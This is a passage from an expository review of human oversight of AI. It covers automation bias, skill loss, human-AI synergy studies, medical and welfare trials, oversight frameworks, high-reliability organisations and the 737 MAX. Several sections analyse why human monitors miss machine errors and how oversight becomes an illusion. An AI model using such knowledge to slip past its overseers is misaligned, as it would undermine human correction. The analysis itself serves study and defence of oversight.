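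Some experimental evidence suggests that people make less effort when they have better AI. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua gave recruiters AI of different quality to help them assess résumés. Collins reports in *Human-AI collaboration* that recruiters with the better AI spent less time on each résumé, followed its recommendations more blindly and performed worse than those with the weaker AI. Dell'Acqua called this "falling asleep at the wheel", according to Harvard D3. Agarwal and colleagues also found that people made less effort when an AI's prediction was confident.

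In Bastani and Cachon's model, some organisations would rationally choose a less reliable AI to keep their reviewers engaged. According to the Wharton summary, a better option is an AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others. Reviewers could then concentrate on the tasks where mistakes are common enough to be worth looking for.

### Loss of skill

Automation bias affects a person's work while the machine is giving advice, whereas loss of skill would also affect work done without it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for this loss in 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share in which the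 doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent.

The study was observational, so something else that changed at the same time could have caused the fall. Critics pointed to workload, which rose from 795 colonoscopies in the first period to 1,382 in the second, counting those with AI, so the doctors may have been more tired or hurried. Three months is also a short time for doctors who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies to lose a skill. They may have become used to waiting for a prompt, a habit that might disappear if they worked without AI for a while. The result is a good reason to monitor unaided performance, but it does not show lasting skill loss.

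*The Institutional Window* (2026) includes a simple model of how much practice a person would need. People gain skill when they deal with an AI failure and lose it on cases they leave to the AI. To keep their skill constant, they must work on at least this share of cases themselves:

Minimum share = γ ÷ (φπ + γ)

Here π is the AI's failure rate, φ is the rate at which people learn from failures, and γ is the rate at which unused skill decays. Suppose φ is five times γ. If the AI fails on 10 percent of cases, people must work on 67 percent of them. If it fails on 1 percent, they must work on 95 percent. A more reliable AI therefore requires more human practice, because people are less likely to learn from each case. The paper's estimate for radiology is more than nine cases in ten, which would remove most of the reason for using the AI.

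That result depends heavily on the assumption that people learn only from the AI's failures. The paper also considers what happens if they learn from checking its correct answers. If they learn half as much from a correct answer as from a failure, the minimum share in the same example drops to 27 percent when the AI fails on 10 percent of cases and 28 percent when it fails on 1 percent. The AI's reliability then makes almost no difference. Radiologists who read a scan properly before looking at the AI's answer probably get useful practice even when the AI is right, so how they check may matter more than how often the AI fails.

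### How well the remedies work

One common proposal is to have people record their own judgement before they see the AI's. Chanda's physicians did this and still abandoned 35 percent of their right answers when the AI disagreed and was wrong. The clinicians in the voice-recording study also judged first, and they abandoned some correct answers when the model proposed wrong ones. Neither experiment included a group that saw the AI's answer first, so the loss might have been larger without this precaution. Everett and colleagues tested both orders in a 2026 randomised trial. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), physicians diagnosed better with the AI than with conventional resources, whether it gave the first opinion or the second.

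Making their own judgment before seeing the AI's also gives people practice and leaves a record of what they thought before the AI influenced them. But it takes up much of the time that the AI was supposed to save.

Explanations have often failed to protect people from a machine's errors. *AI Consilium* describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and adding visual explanations did not eliminate the harm. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* adds that explanations can occasionally increase people's trust in wrong recommendations, as the citations may have done in Chanda's experiment.

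Showing people how uncertain the AI is can help them focus on the cases most likely to need attention, but it also shows them where they can be less careful. Agarwal and colleagues found that the best policy was to automate the cases in which the AI was confident and give people the uncertain ones along with the AI's prediction. Showing the prediction added almost nothing to the benefit of dividing the cases. Under this policy, nobody checks the cases in which the AI is confident. If it is confident in 800 of 1,000 cases and wrong in 8 of those, nobody will catch the 8 errors. This may be acceptable for routine work, but the policy is a poor choice if confident mistakes are the most dangerous ones.

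Yin and colleagues propose that employers plant some wrong AI outputs, whose correct answers are already known, among the cases a reviewer sees and pay a bonus for each one corrected. If 5 percent of cases contain a planted error and the bonus is a little over $20, a reviewer in the earlier example earns on average slightly more than $1 per case by checking, which is enough to compensate for the effort. The incentive no longer depends on how often the AI fails. The proof assumes that reviewers respond rationally to the bonus and cannot recognise planted errors without checking, so it does not show how many more errors real reviewers would catch. Employers can also use planted errors to measure how well people check.

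Bainbridge thought it was a mistake to raise a computer's failure rate artificially, because operators would stop trusting the system. She cited an experiment in which computer assistance made performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and had the added work of checking the computer. If reviewers know that their employer planted the errors, they may not blame the AI, but they will still have to examine more outputs closely. A hospital that plants errors would also need a reliable way to stop them from affecting a patient's treatment.

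Rotation could address both fading attention and loss of skill. The vigilance research gives a reason to replace the person on watch before their attention fades, and regular work without the machine keeps skills in use. Bainbridge suggested giving operators manual control for a short period in every shift. *The oversight paradox* calls for similar practice in office work, giving the example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts and may become worse at noticing what a draft has left out. Neither proposal includes a measurement of its effect on how many machine errors people later catch.

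Working without AI also has a downside if the AI improves decisions. In Chanda's experiment, physicians were 11.8 percentage points less accurate before they saw the AI's answer, so practicing without it on real patients could mean more mistakes. Simulators and old cases with known answers avoid that risk. Bainbridge warned that nobody can simulate unknown faults and recommended that training teach general strategies for solving problems instead of fixed responses.

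## Whether a person and an AI together do better than either alone

People who check an AI's work imperfectly may still catch enough errors to make the checking worthwhile. Researchers can test this by giving the same task to people alone, to an AI alone and to people using the AI. Whether they consider the combination a success depends on whether they compare it with the people alone or the AI alone.

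### Why the comparison decides the verdict

Suppose an insurer has 1,000 claims to assess. A clerk working alone decides 700 correctly, the AI alone decides 900 correctly, and the clerk using the AI decides 820 correctly. A study that compared the clerk with and without the AI would report 120 more correct decisions with it. But the AI alone would have decided 80 more correctly than the clerk using it.

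Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, call the first result human augmentation, which means that the combination does better than the person alone. Synergy requires it to beat the AI as well. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, use the word "complementarity" for the same thing and define it in terms of errors:

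Errors together < min(errors of the person alone, errors of the AI alone)

In the example, the clerk makes 300 errors alone, the AI makes 100 alone, and the two together make 180. There is no synergy, because together they make more errors than the AI does alone.

The right comparison depends on what the insurer would otherwise do. If the law requires a person to decide every claim, the AI cannot work alone, so the useful measure is augmentation, meaning whether the clerk does better with the AI than without it. If the insurer is free to automate, it needs to know whether the clerk and the AI together do better than the AI alone.

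Synergy is also an incomplete measure of quality. If a clerk is right 30 percent of the time, an AI 35 percent, and the two together 40 percent, they have achieved synergy, but no insurer would accept that accuracy. Ferrario and colleagues add that the definition ignores the size of the gain and the effort it took, and that an average gain can hide worse results for some groups of people. Nobody can calculate synergy until the right answers are known, so the clerk can't use it to decide whether to trust the AI on the next claim.

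### The average result

Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments that had measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. The experiments used different scales, so the researchers converted the 370 effect sizes to a common one, Hedges' g. This is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual results vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

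People using AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but the combination did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23 (95 percent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The combination beat the person alone by 0.46 when the person was the stronger of the two, and fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was stronger.

One research team used the same experimental design for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73 percent of the time. Two of these tasks illustrate the split. The last column below, which is calculated rather than measured, gives the share of cases in which the person, the AI or both would be right if their errors were independent. This is the best a person choosing between the two answers could do.

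| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI | At least one right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | 88% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | 95% |

Synergy was possible in both tasks, but participants achieved it only in the bird task. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI. Participants who could barely tell fake reviews from real ones had little basis for deciding whether to trust the AI when it disagreed with them. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test it.

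In more than 95 percent of the combinations, the person made the final decision after receiving the AI's output. The average therefore mostly reflects this one arrangement, which is exposed to automation bias. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of a task in advance. Their average gain was 0.22, but with so few experiments this could easily be chance. The average was also higher for tasks in which people created something, such as a text or an image (+0.19), than for tasks in which they chose among fixed options (−0.27). The difference between the two was statistically significant, though the gain for creative tasks was not.

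The experiments date from January 2020 to June 2023, before most of the language models people now use at work. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI with almost entirely different studies. By October 2026 they had 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People using AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, by 0.35. Leaving out experiments with unusual results reduced the shortfall to 0.20.

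Only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes came with a measurement of the AI alone. The rest, more than 90 percent, can show that AI helps people but not whether a person and an AI together do better than the AI alone. Among the 171, combinations that divided the work did better than those that did not, but the researchers warn that other differences between the experiments could explain this.

AI agents also did most of the work of finding the papers and extracting the numbers. A model from a different company rechecked samples and agreed with 90 percent of the decisions made from abstracts and 83 percent of those made from full papers. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that the two models may still have made similar mistakes.

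A person and a language model together can do better than either alone. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) reports an experiment in which people answered 55.5 percent of questions correctly alone, and with OpenAI's GPT-4o they did better than GPT-4o did by itself. They improved even on questions that GPT-4o could not solve alone, so they were not simply copying its answers. A wrong or partial answer may still contain a fact or a method that a person can use. But GPT-4o dates from 2024, and people have less to add to a model that makes fewer mistakes.

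### Whether people can learn when to trust an AI

Most participants in the earlier experiments had little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, examined how the 74 papers in the 2024 analysis treated participants. Typically, people attended one session, judged about 30 cases without practice, and never learned which of their answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 gave this feedback in any condition.

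| Condition | Effect sizes | Average synergy (95% credible interval) |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 272 | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) |
| Feedback | 98 | +0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
| AI explanations but no feedback | 148 | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |
| AI explanations and feedback | 24 | +0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |

The last two rows suggest why explanations have often failed to protect people from an AI's errors. People can work out which kinds of explanation tend to accompany mistakes only if they learn the right answer after each case.

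The reanalysis does not establish that feedback produces synergy. The intervals for both feedback conditions include zero, and the most encouraging figure comes from only 24 effect sizes. None of the studies assigned some participants to receive feedback and others not to, so the reanalysis compares different studies with different tasks. Researchers might be more likely to give feedback on tasks that people can do well, where synergy is more common anyway. Berger and colleagues repeated the analysis with each of the earlier study's other factors added in turn, including whether the person or the AI did better alone, and the direction of the effect stayed the same. This makes it less likely that any one of those factors explains the result, but a combination of them, or a factor nobody recorded, still could. Berger and colleagues call for experiments that vary feedback directly.

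They also argue that their figures may understate the benefit of learning, because most studies averaged early cases, before people had learned anything, with later ones. In three studies that published results case by case, participants learned to follow an AI that was better than they were, provided they had informative signals to learn from. Following the AI brings the combined performance closer to the AI's own, but to exceed it, people also have to learn which cases the AI gets wrong.

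People may have less chance to learn at work than in an experiment with feedback, because someone who misses a tumour finds out late, if at all. The reanalysis is another reason to let people practise on old cases with known answers, but it doesn't show how much such practice would improve their work.

### A trial of a whole screening service

An organisation can use an AI to decide how many people review a case, as well as to advise them. The Swedish MASAI trial, whose final results appeared in January 2026, tested this in breast screening by randomly assigning 105,934 women to one of two groups. In the standard group, two radiologists read each woman's X-rays without AI. In the other, an AI scored each examination for risk, and the score determined whether one or two radiologists read it. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

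The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last screening. The readers missed some of these cancers, and others grew after the X-ray. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, gives the rates, and Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the number of cases and the reduction in reading.

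| | With AI | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening caught) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom readers did not recall) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Screen-reading workload | 44% lower | – |

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method could be worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance. The margin was 20 percent, so the researchers had to rule out an interval cancer rate more than 1.2 times the standard one. The observed ratio was 0.88, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the AI arrangement passed. But the true effect could plausibly be anything from a 35 percent fall to an 18 percent rise, so the trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. For a hospital short of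 radiologists, a similar result with 44 percent less reading may be reason enough to switch.

The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, but its value to patients is less certain. The figures imply that screening caught about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, a difference of 76, while the number of interval cancers differed by only 11. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have been diagnosed within two years without AI. Some would have been found at a later screening, so detecting them sooner allowed earlier treatment. Others might never have caused harm. Lund University describes the additional cancers as mostly small invasive ones that had not reached the lymph nodes, which is consistent with successful early detection, but the trial did not follow women long enough to tell the two groups apart.

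MASAI cannot show that radiologists and AI do better together than either does alone, because no group had its X-rays read by AI alone. It also did not separate the effects of the AI's two jobs, so the benefit could have come from the marks, from the sorting, or from radiologists taking more care with scans they knew the AI had rated as risky. The trial compared the combined system, including its software, risk thresholds and rules about who reads what, with the service women would otherwise have received. A hospital choosing between the two needs this comparison. The result does not depend on assuming that people and AI fail independently, because the trial counted what happened to the women.

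In the earlier British trial, giving single readers a marking tool barely changed the share of cancers they missed. The Swedish MASAI trial used both sorting and much newer software, so either or both could explain the difference in results.

### Directing people to different errors

Sorting can help people focus on the cases that matter most in other fields too. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) reports a simulation of it for the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program, which helps low-income households in the United States buy food. From October 2027, states whose payment errors reach 6 percent or more of benefits will have to pay part of the programme's cost. Experienced staff can check cases before the money goes out, but states do not have enough staff to check every case.

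Chohlas-Wood compared three ways to direct these checks. In risk-based review, a statistical model ranks cases by how likely they are to contain an error, and staff search selected parts of the riskiest ones. In AI-based review, a language model reads every file and flags specific discrepancies, such as wages that do not match a payslip, for staff to confirm. In combined review, staff check the flags first and then search the unflagged cases in order of risk.

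Of 27 jurisdictions that started at or above the threshold, AI flags brought 19 below it, risk-based review brought 25 and combined review brought 26. Where both risk-based and combined review succeeded, risk-based review typically cost about seven times as much. Chohlas-Wood assumed that an AI could not detect information missing from the file, such as income from a job the applicant never mentioned, so flags alone failed in some states. In Massachusetts, staff ran out of flags to check before the state reached its target. The ordinary searches then found kinds of errors that the AI could not.

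Both advantages depend heavily on the assumptions. These are that checking a flag takes 5 minutes, 80 percent of flags are real errors, and staff correct 80 percent of those, so an hour's work corrects about 7.7 errors. An ordinary search of one part of a case is assumed to take 10 minutes and to succeed half the time when there is something to find. Even if every part contained an error, an hour of searching would succeed in only three parts. Chohlas-Wood varied these figures one at a time, and combined review remained cheaper than risk-based review in most jurisdictions where both worked.

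The simulation assumes that an ordinary search is as likely to find an undisclosed job as a typing mistake, which is harder to defend. If the file contains no trace of the job, staff would have to look elsewhere, for example by contacting employers, and ten minutes may not be enough. The simulation also treats detections and corrections as independent and assumes that staff remain equally careful however good the flags are. Its results support running a pilot, since no one has yet shown that an AI can detect these errors reliably. They do not show whether the AI would do better without staff, because staff confirm every correction in all three arrangements.

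### When the AI is much stronger than its checker

In October 2026, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* reported results for MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents question a simulated patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for physicians who could consult reference materials. On more ordinary emergency cases, the figures were 80 and 47 percent.

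Suppose one of those physicians had to approve each of the system's diagnoses of the hard cases, and that the physician and the system erred independently. In 1,000 cases, the system would be wrong in 170, and the physician would be right in about 61 of those. A physician who overruled the system only in those 61 cases would raise accuracy from 83 to 89 percent. But in about 531 other cases, the system would be right and the physician wrong. To avoid making the results worse, the physician would have to be almost nine times as likely to overrule the system in any of the 61 cases as in any of the 531.

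The same calculation for the fake hotel reviews gives a ratio of only about 2.2, but participants still did worse than the AI alone. If the same cases are hard for both the physician and the system, the physician can correct fewer of the system's errors, and the required ratio is higher than nine.

박 (2026), in the Korean news report *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, notes that the physicians were internists and general practitioners, although hospitals usually give such cases to specialists or teams. As a checker, a specialist who was right 70 percent of the time would need a ratio of only about two. The study was also a simulation and did not measure patient outcomes, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). The study is strong evidence that an AI can outperform generalists at working through a difficult case, but not that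 a hospital should remove its specialists.

Ezekiel Emanuel, a former White House health policy adviser, and three co-authors go further in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an essay in the medical journal *JAMA*. They argue that AI alone will probably soon do better than physicians using AI at tasks such as diagnosis and choosing tests. Humans in or on the loop to correct an AI, they write in a passage quoted by Medical Economics, are "likely to worsen rather than improve" its performance. Their evidence includes the 2024 meta-analysis and a study in which the median score for diagnostic reasoning was 92 percent for GPT-4 alone and 76 percent for physicians using it. They make an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians.

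The argument fits the average results, but those come mostly from arrangements in which a person could overrule anything. The medical evidence is also weaker than it sounds, because nearly all of it comes from written cases and simulations. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) points this out, and adds that two of the four authors have commercial interests in autonomous care. Physicians also do not always make a stronger AI less accurate. In an experiment that the statistician Wei Xing discussed for the Science Media Centre, physicians using GPT-4 scored 41 percent on decisions about managing patients, about the same as GPT-4 alone at 42 percent, while physicians without it scored 34 percent.

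John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association, said in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that physicians have to be in the loop, and asked whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them. Many people would not, but their preference does not show that a physician's approval makes a diagnosis more accurate. The physicians Parsons and Rodman have a better answer, summarised in UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026). They accept that AI increasingly matches or surpasses doctors at diagnosis, but say that doctors should still be the ones to weigh a patient's circumstances, accept risk and take responsibility for the outcome. A doctor could accept the AI's diagnosis of a slow-growing cancer and still agree with a frail patient not to operate. This job is different from the AI's, so doctors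 do not need to be better at diagnosis to do it.

A weaker checker can also be worth having if some errors are much worse than others, as Vaccaro and colleagues noted in 2024. Suppose an AI alone makes 20 errors in 1,000 cases, 4 of them life-threatening, while the AI and a physician together make 26, only 1 of them life-threatening. The combination is less accurate overall, but if a hospital considers a life-threatening error ten times as bad as any other, the AI's errors add up to 56 and the combination's to 35. The physician is useful here because they recognise the most dangerous mistakes, but a study that reports only overall accuracy cannot show whether real physicians do so.

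## What a person and an organisation need in order to correct a machine

A physician who recognises an AI's most dangerous mistakes can prevent harm only if they can act on them. The fourth premise in the case for combined systems is that the person checking the machine has the knowledge, time and power to correct an error. Designers and employers decide much of this before the person starts work, when they choose what the screen displays, how many cases each reviewer gets and what happens to someone who stops the machine.

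### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They argue that a person can do this reliably only under four conditions. Causal power means the person's actions can change what the system does or what results from it. Epistemic access means the person knows enough about the situation, including which action would reduce the risk. Self-control means they can choose an action and carry it out. Fitting intentions means they want to do the job properly.

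A person can lack any one of these while having the other three. Suppose a factory worker sees that a robot is about to injure a colleague and hits the stop button at once, but the button is broken. The worker lacks only causal power. Sterz and colleagues call such a button a "pseudo-option", and they also use the term when an organisation ignores the person's actions by default.

If an admissions officer is alert, fair-minded and able to overrule any score an AI gives to a university applicant, but sees the scores without the applications, the officer lacks only epistemic access. The officer has no way to tell which scores are wrong.

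Sterz and colleagues illustrate a loss of self-control with a person who oversees a fleet of autonomous vehicles, in a job so dull that anyone's mind would wander. Even with a clear display, a working stop control and a sincere wish to prevent crashes, the person may fail to act. Severe lack of sleep can have the same effect.

Their example of unfitting intentions is a racist who oversees a university admissions system and deliberately overrules high rankings for people of colour. This overseer can have all the information, power and concentration the job requires. Conflicts between two legitimate duties are probably more common. For example, a hiring manager may have to correct unfair AI rankings and also invite only the strongest candidates. These duties conflict if the only way to correct the unfairness is to invite people who look weaker on paper.

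The conditions are harder to separate in practice, because someone whose mind has wandered also stops knowing what the vehicles are doing. Markus Langer and Sarah Sterz treated control and power as one condition when they presented the theory at a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the report on the seminar by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, lists all four. Keeping them separate helps an employer choose a remedy, since a better display will not fix a broken stop button, nor will a rest break help an officer who cannot see the applications.

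The theory is less helpful for deciding whether a particular reviewer is good enough. Sterz and colleagues define epistemic access as "sufficient" knowledge, and they accept that what is sufficient varies by task. A generalist may have the full patient file and still not know enough to correct a diagnostic AI that is right more than twice as often as they are. An employer can find out whether its reviewers know enough only by testing how well they catch errors.

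Time affects more than one condition. Sterz and colleagues point out that someone with a few seconds to respond to a warning may not understand it, and someone with a split second to override an output may be unable to press the button in time. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), Faas, Kerstan and colleagues gave groups of psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 answers to test questions, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every test and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to concentrate on borderline grades, or on points the AI seemed likely to have awarded wrongly. The study examined how people experienced the work and did not measure which approach caught more errors. Even so, an employer who allows 15 seconds per case is in effect choosing to leave most cases without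 a proper check.

A reviewer who has to explain their decisions may prepare more carefully, but Sterz and colleagues warn that one who must file a report after every override may let a doubtful output stand. An employer could even out the burden by also asking for reasons in a sample of cases where the reviewer agreed with the AI.

By the same account, causal power, epistemic access and self-control are what make a person morally responsible for an outcome, so a reviewer who lacks one of them is both a poor safeguard and a poor candidate for blame. People seem to sense this. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment on overseeing a drone that crashed, in which participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to the crash than those who had one. The experiment measured feelings, so it does not show whether people without real power also pay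 less attention.

### Oversight of one case and of many

Correcting a machine usually involves more than the person at the screen. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework that grew out of the Dagstuhl seminar, divides an organisation's use of AI into two layers. The task layer contains the job itself, the AI, the people who use it and the rules they work under. The oversight layer contains the people assigned to reduce the task layer's risks, along with their own tools and rules. Overseers repeatedly monitor the task, assess the risk, decide whether to act, intervene if needed and monitor the result.

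One person can work in both layers. Gaube and colleagues give the example of a hospital where an AI looks for bleeding in CT scans of the head. It highlights suspect areas, estimates the probability of a bleed and moves urgent scans up the list. A radiologist is working in the task layer when they use these marks to reach a diagnosis, and is doing oversight when they notice that a mark is wrong and override it.

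Gaube and colleagues then divide oversight itself into at least three kinds, which differ in what people watch and how quickly they can act.

| | Real-time | Systemic | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does it | The radiologist reporting the scan | Senior radiologists, safety teams and system designers | Compliance officers and regulators |
| What they watch | The AI's output for one patient, alongside the scan and the patient's history | Patterns across patients, such as a cluster of overrides after a software update | Audits, reports of harm and signs of unapproved use |
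| When they act | While reading the scan | Every week or month, or after an incident | At periodic audits, or after a serious incident |
| What they can do | Override the AI, ask for a second opinion or call the stroke team | Retrain, restrict or suspend the AI, or change how staff use it | Order corrections, impose penalties or withdraw approval |

Some failures are visible only across many cases. Suppose the hospital installs a new scanner, and the share of bleeds that the AI misses rises from 5 to 10 percent. A radiologist who sees ten bleeds a month would go from finding about one miss every two months to about one a month, and might easily overlook the increase. Across 20 such radiologists, the expected number of misses would rise from 10 a month to 20, which a safety team could notice.

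A hospital's safety team can count only those of the AI's misses that somebody has found and recorded. If radiologists begin to trust scans the AI has left unmarked, they will find fewer of its misses, and the AI will appear to have improved. The team's monthly review would then overlook the same misses as the radiologists. The hospital therefore needs evidence that does not depend on those radiologists, such as patients' later diagnoses.

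The failure rates of the three kinds of oversight also can't be multiplied together as if the three were parallel checks. If the radiologist misses a bleed tonight, a review next month can't help that patient, although it may help later ones. Even the radiologist's own check requires all five preconditions that Gaube and colleagues name: the relevant information must be available, the overseer must notice it, interpret it correctly and be able to act, and a suitable action must exist. If each held in 95 percent of cases, independently of the others, all five would hold in only 77 percent.

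Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template and filled it in for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found that two designated overseers might each leave a problem to the other. Finding such a gap on paper takes little effort and is worthwhile, but Gaube and colleagues did not measure whether organisations that use the template have fewer failures. They also warn that having overseers can create an illusion of control, especially where productivity targets reward people for accepting the AI's output quickly.

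### High-reliability organisations

In the 1980s and 1990s, researchers including Todd LaPorte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts studied how nuclear power plants, aircraft carriers and electricity grids ran hazardous technology with so few serious accidents. Dietterich summarises their findings as five traits, following a 1999 paper by Karl Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld. The last column of the table below applies each trait to the brain-scan example.

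| Trait | What the organisation does | In a hospital that uses AI to find bleeds |
|---|---|---|
| Preoccupation with failure | Studies every error and near miss, and takes a long run without failures as a reason to look harder | Staff investigate a bleed that the AI missed even though the radiologist caught it |
| Reluctance to simplify | Employs people with varied expertise who challenge one another's explanations | An engineer asks whether the scanner, and not the software, caused a run of false alarms |
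| Sensitivity to operations | Always has a small group who know in detail what the system is doing | Someone on every shift knows whether scans are reaching the AI |
| Commitment to resilience | Practises improvising when something unexpected happens | The night team rehearses working without the AI |
| Under-specified structures | Lets anyone raise an alarm and halt operations, and gives decisions to whoever has the expertise | A trainee can suspend the AI without waiting for a manager |

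Dietterich argues that in high-risk work, people and AI together must have these traits. An AI would help by monitoring its own behaviour, the team's behaviour and the surroundings for anomalies. It would also need some model of its own expertise and the staff's, so that it could send each problem to the right person. The staff, in turn, would need to be able to predict its behaviour.

He also proposes that AI should monitor people for overconfidence, complacency and reduced attention, and be able to halt operations when it detects them. This would address weaknesses that people are bad at noticing in themselves. But it would also add a machine whose false alarms somebody has to handle, and it would suit only work that can safely stop, unlike a hospital's emergency scans, which have to continue even if software judges the radiologist to be tired.

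Dietterich also concludes that nobody should deploy AI where the surrounding organisation cannot achieve high reliability. He therefore objects to facial recognition in police body cameras, because an officer in a confrontation has no time to check an alert. The organisation can do little to help at that moment, since colleagues cannot offer a different interpretation and a review of near misses comes too late. Better training could make the officer more sceptical of alerts in general, but it would not help them tell whether a particular alert is true. A police force can avoid the problem by not sending alerts to officers in a confrontation, which amounts to accepting Dietterich's conclusion.

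The five traits may not cause reliability. The researchers wanted to learn how organisations avoided accidents, so they studied mainly those that had avoided them. Suppose 100 organisations each have a 5 percent chance of a serious accident every year. About 36 of them would have none in 20 years by luck alone, and anyone who studied only those 36 might credit their safety to whatever habits they shared. A better test would compare organisations with similar hazards and different records. Perrow made a more basic objection, that some catastrophic accidents are unavoidable in sufficiently complex systems, however good the organisation is.

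Even if the traits do work, other organisations may be unable to copy them. Preparing for rare failures requires spare staff and frequent practice, and a hospital with a backlog of scans may lack both. Letting anyone halt operations is also much easier where a halt is safe and management will accept the disruption. Dietterich cites an example from the military analyst Paul Scharre. After the Vincennes, a US Navy cruiser with the autonomous Aegis defence system, accidentally shot down an Iranian airliner and killed everyone on board, the Navy adopted high-reliability practices on its Aegis cruisers. This shows that an organisation can adopt the practices deliberately, but it is weaker evidence that they prevent accidents, because such events were rare before the change as well.

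The individual traits have support independent of these studies. For example, people who never work without a machine may lose skill, and a near miss is a chance to find a fault before it harms anyone. An employer therefore has reason to adopt these traits, but not to assume that they will make its AI safe.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The software that pushed the nose down in the two 737 MAX crashes was called MCAS. Boeing added it because the aircraft's larger engines tended to push the nose up in some conditions. The aircraft had two sensors that measured its angle to the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one on each flight. If that sensor wrongly reported a steep angle, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. The pilots could reverse this with a switch, but five seconds later MCAS would push the nose down again.

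Boeing relied on the pilots to deal with such a fault. According to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, a 2019 report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, the company assumed that pilots would readily recognise an unwanted movement, act immediately to relieve the force on the controls, and need no exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed that they would follow a memorised procedure, using two switches to cut electrical power to the stabiliser's motor and then adjusting the stabiliser by hand. On this basis Boeing classified the hazard as "major", two levels below "catastrophic".

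The assumed reaction time was about four seconds, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Under the same classification, Boeing did not have to give MCAS a second sensor. The table compares the assumption with what pilots did in Boeing's simulator in 2012 and on three flights in 2018 and 2019.

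| | Pilots' reaction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing's assumption | Recognise the fault and respond in about 4 seconds | Safe flight |
| One simulator pilot | Responded in about 4 seconds, with help from a colleague | Recovered |
| Another simulator pilot | Took more than 10 seconds | Judged the failure "catastrophic" |
| Lion Air, the flight before the crash | Countered several nose-down movements, used the cutout switches, turned the power back on, then cut it again | Landed |
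| Lion Air flight 610 | Countered more than 20 movements in about six minutes, the last few only partly | Crashed, killing 189 |
| Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 | Countered two movements, the first only partly, then apparently used the switches but later restored power | Crashed, killing 157 |

Boeing's simulator tests made the task too easy because they moved the stabiliser as MCAS would, but did not simulate the faulty sensor that might cause it to move. On the real flights, the faulty sensor also made the captain's control column shake, warning of an imminent stall, and set off alerts that the speed and altitude readings disagreed. The fault that caused the software to fail also made that failure harder to diagnose. A reliability analysis would need the chance that pilots fail when the sensor has failed and set off all these alarms, which Boeing had not tested.

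The pilots plainly had fitting intentions, but they mainly lacked epistemic access. The two Lion Air crews did not know that MCAS existed. Before the Ethiopian flight, Boeing had disclosed the system, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had told pilots to use the cutout switches and leave them off. But nothing showed that crew which of several alarms to deal with first. The pilots had causal power at the start, but it shrank as they tried to work out what was happening. Indonesian investigators found in a simulator that after two uncorrected MCAS activations the control column became too heavy to move. The Ethiopian crew seem to have found the right switches, but by then the aircraft was trimmed nose-down, and they had to keep pulling to hold it level.

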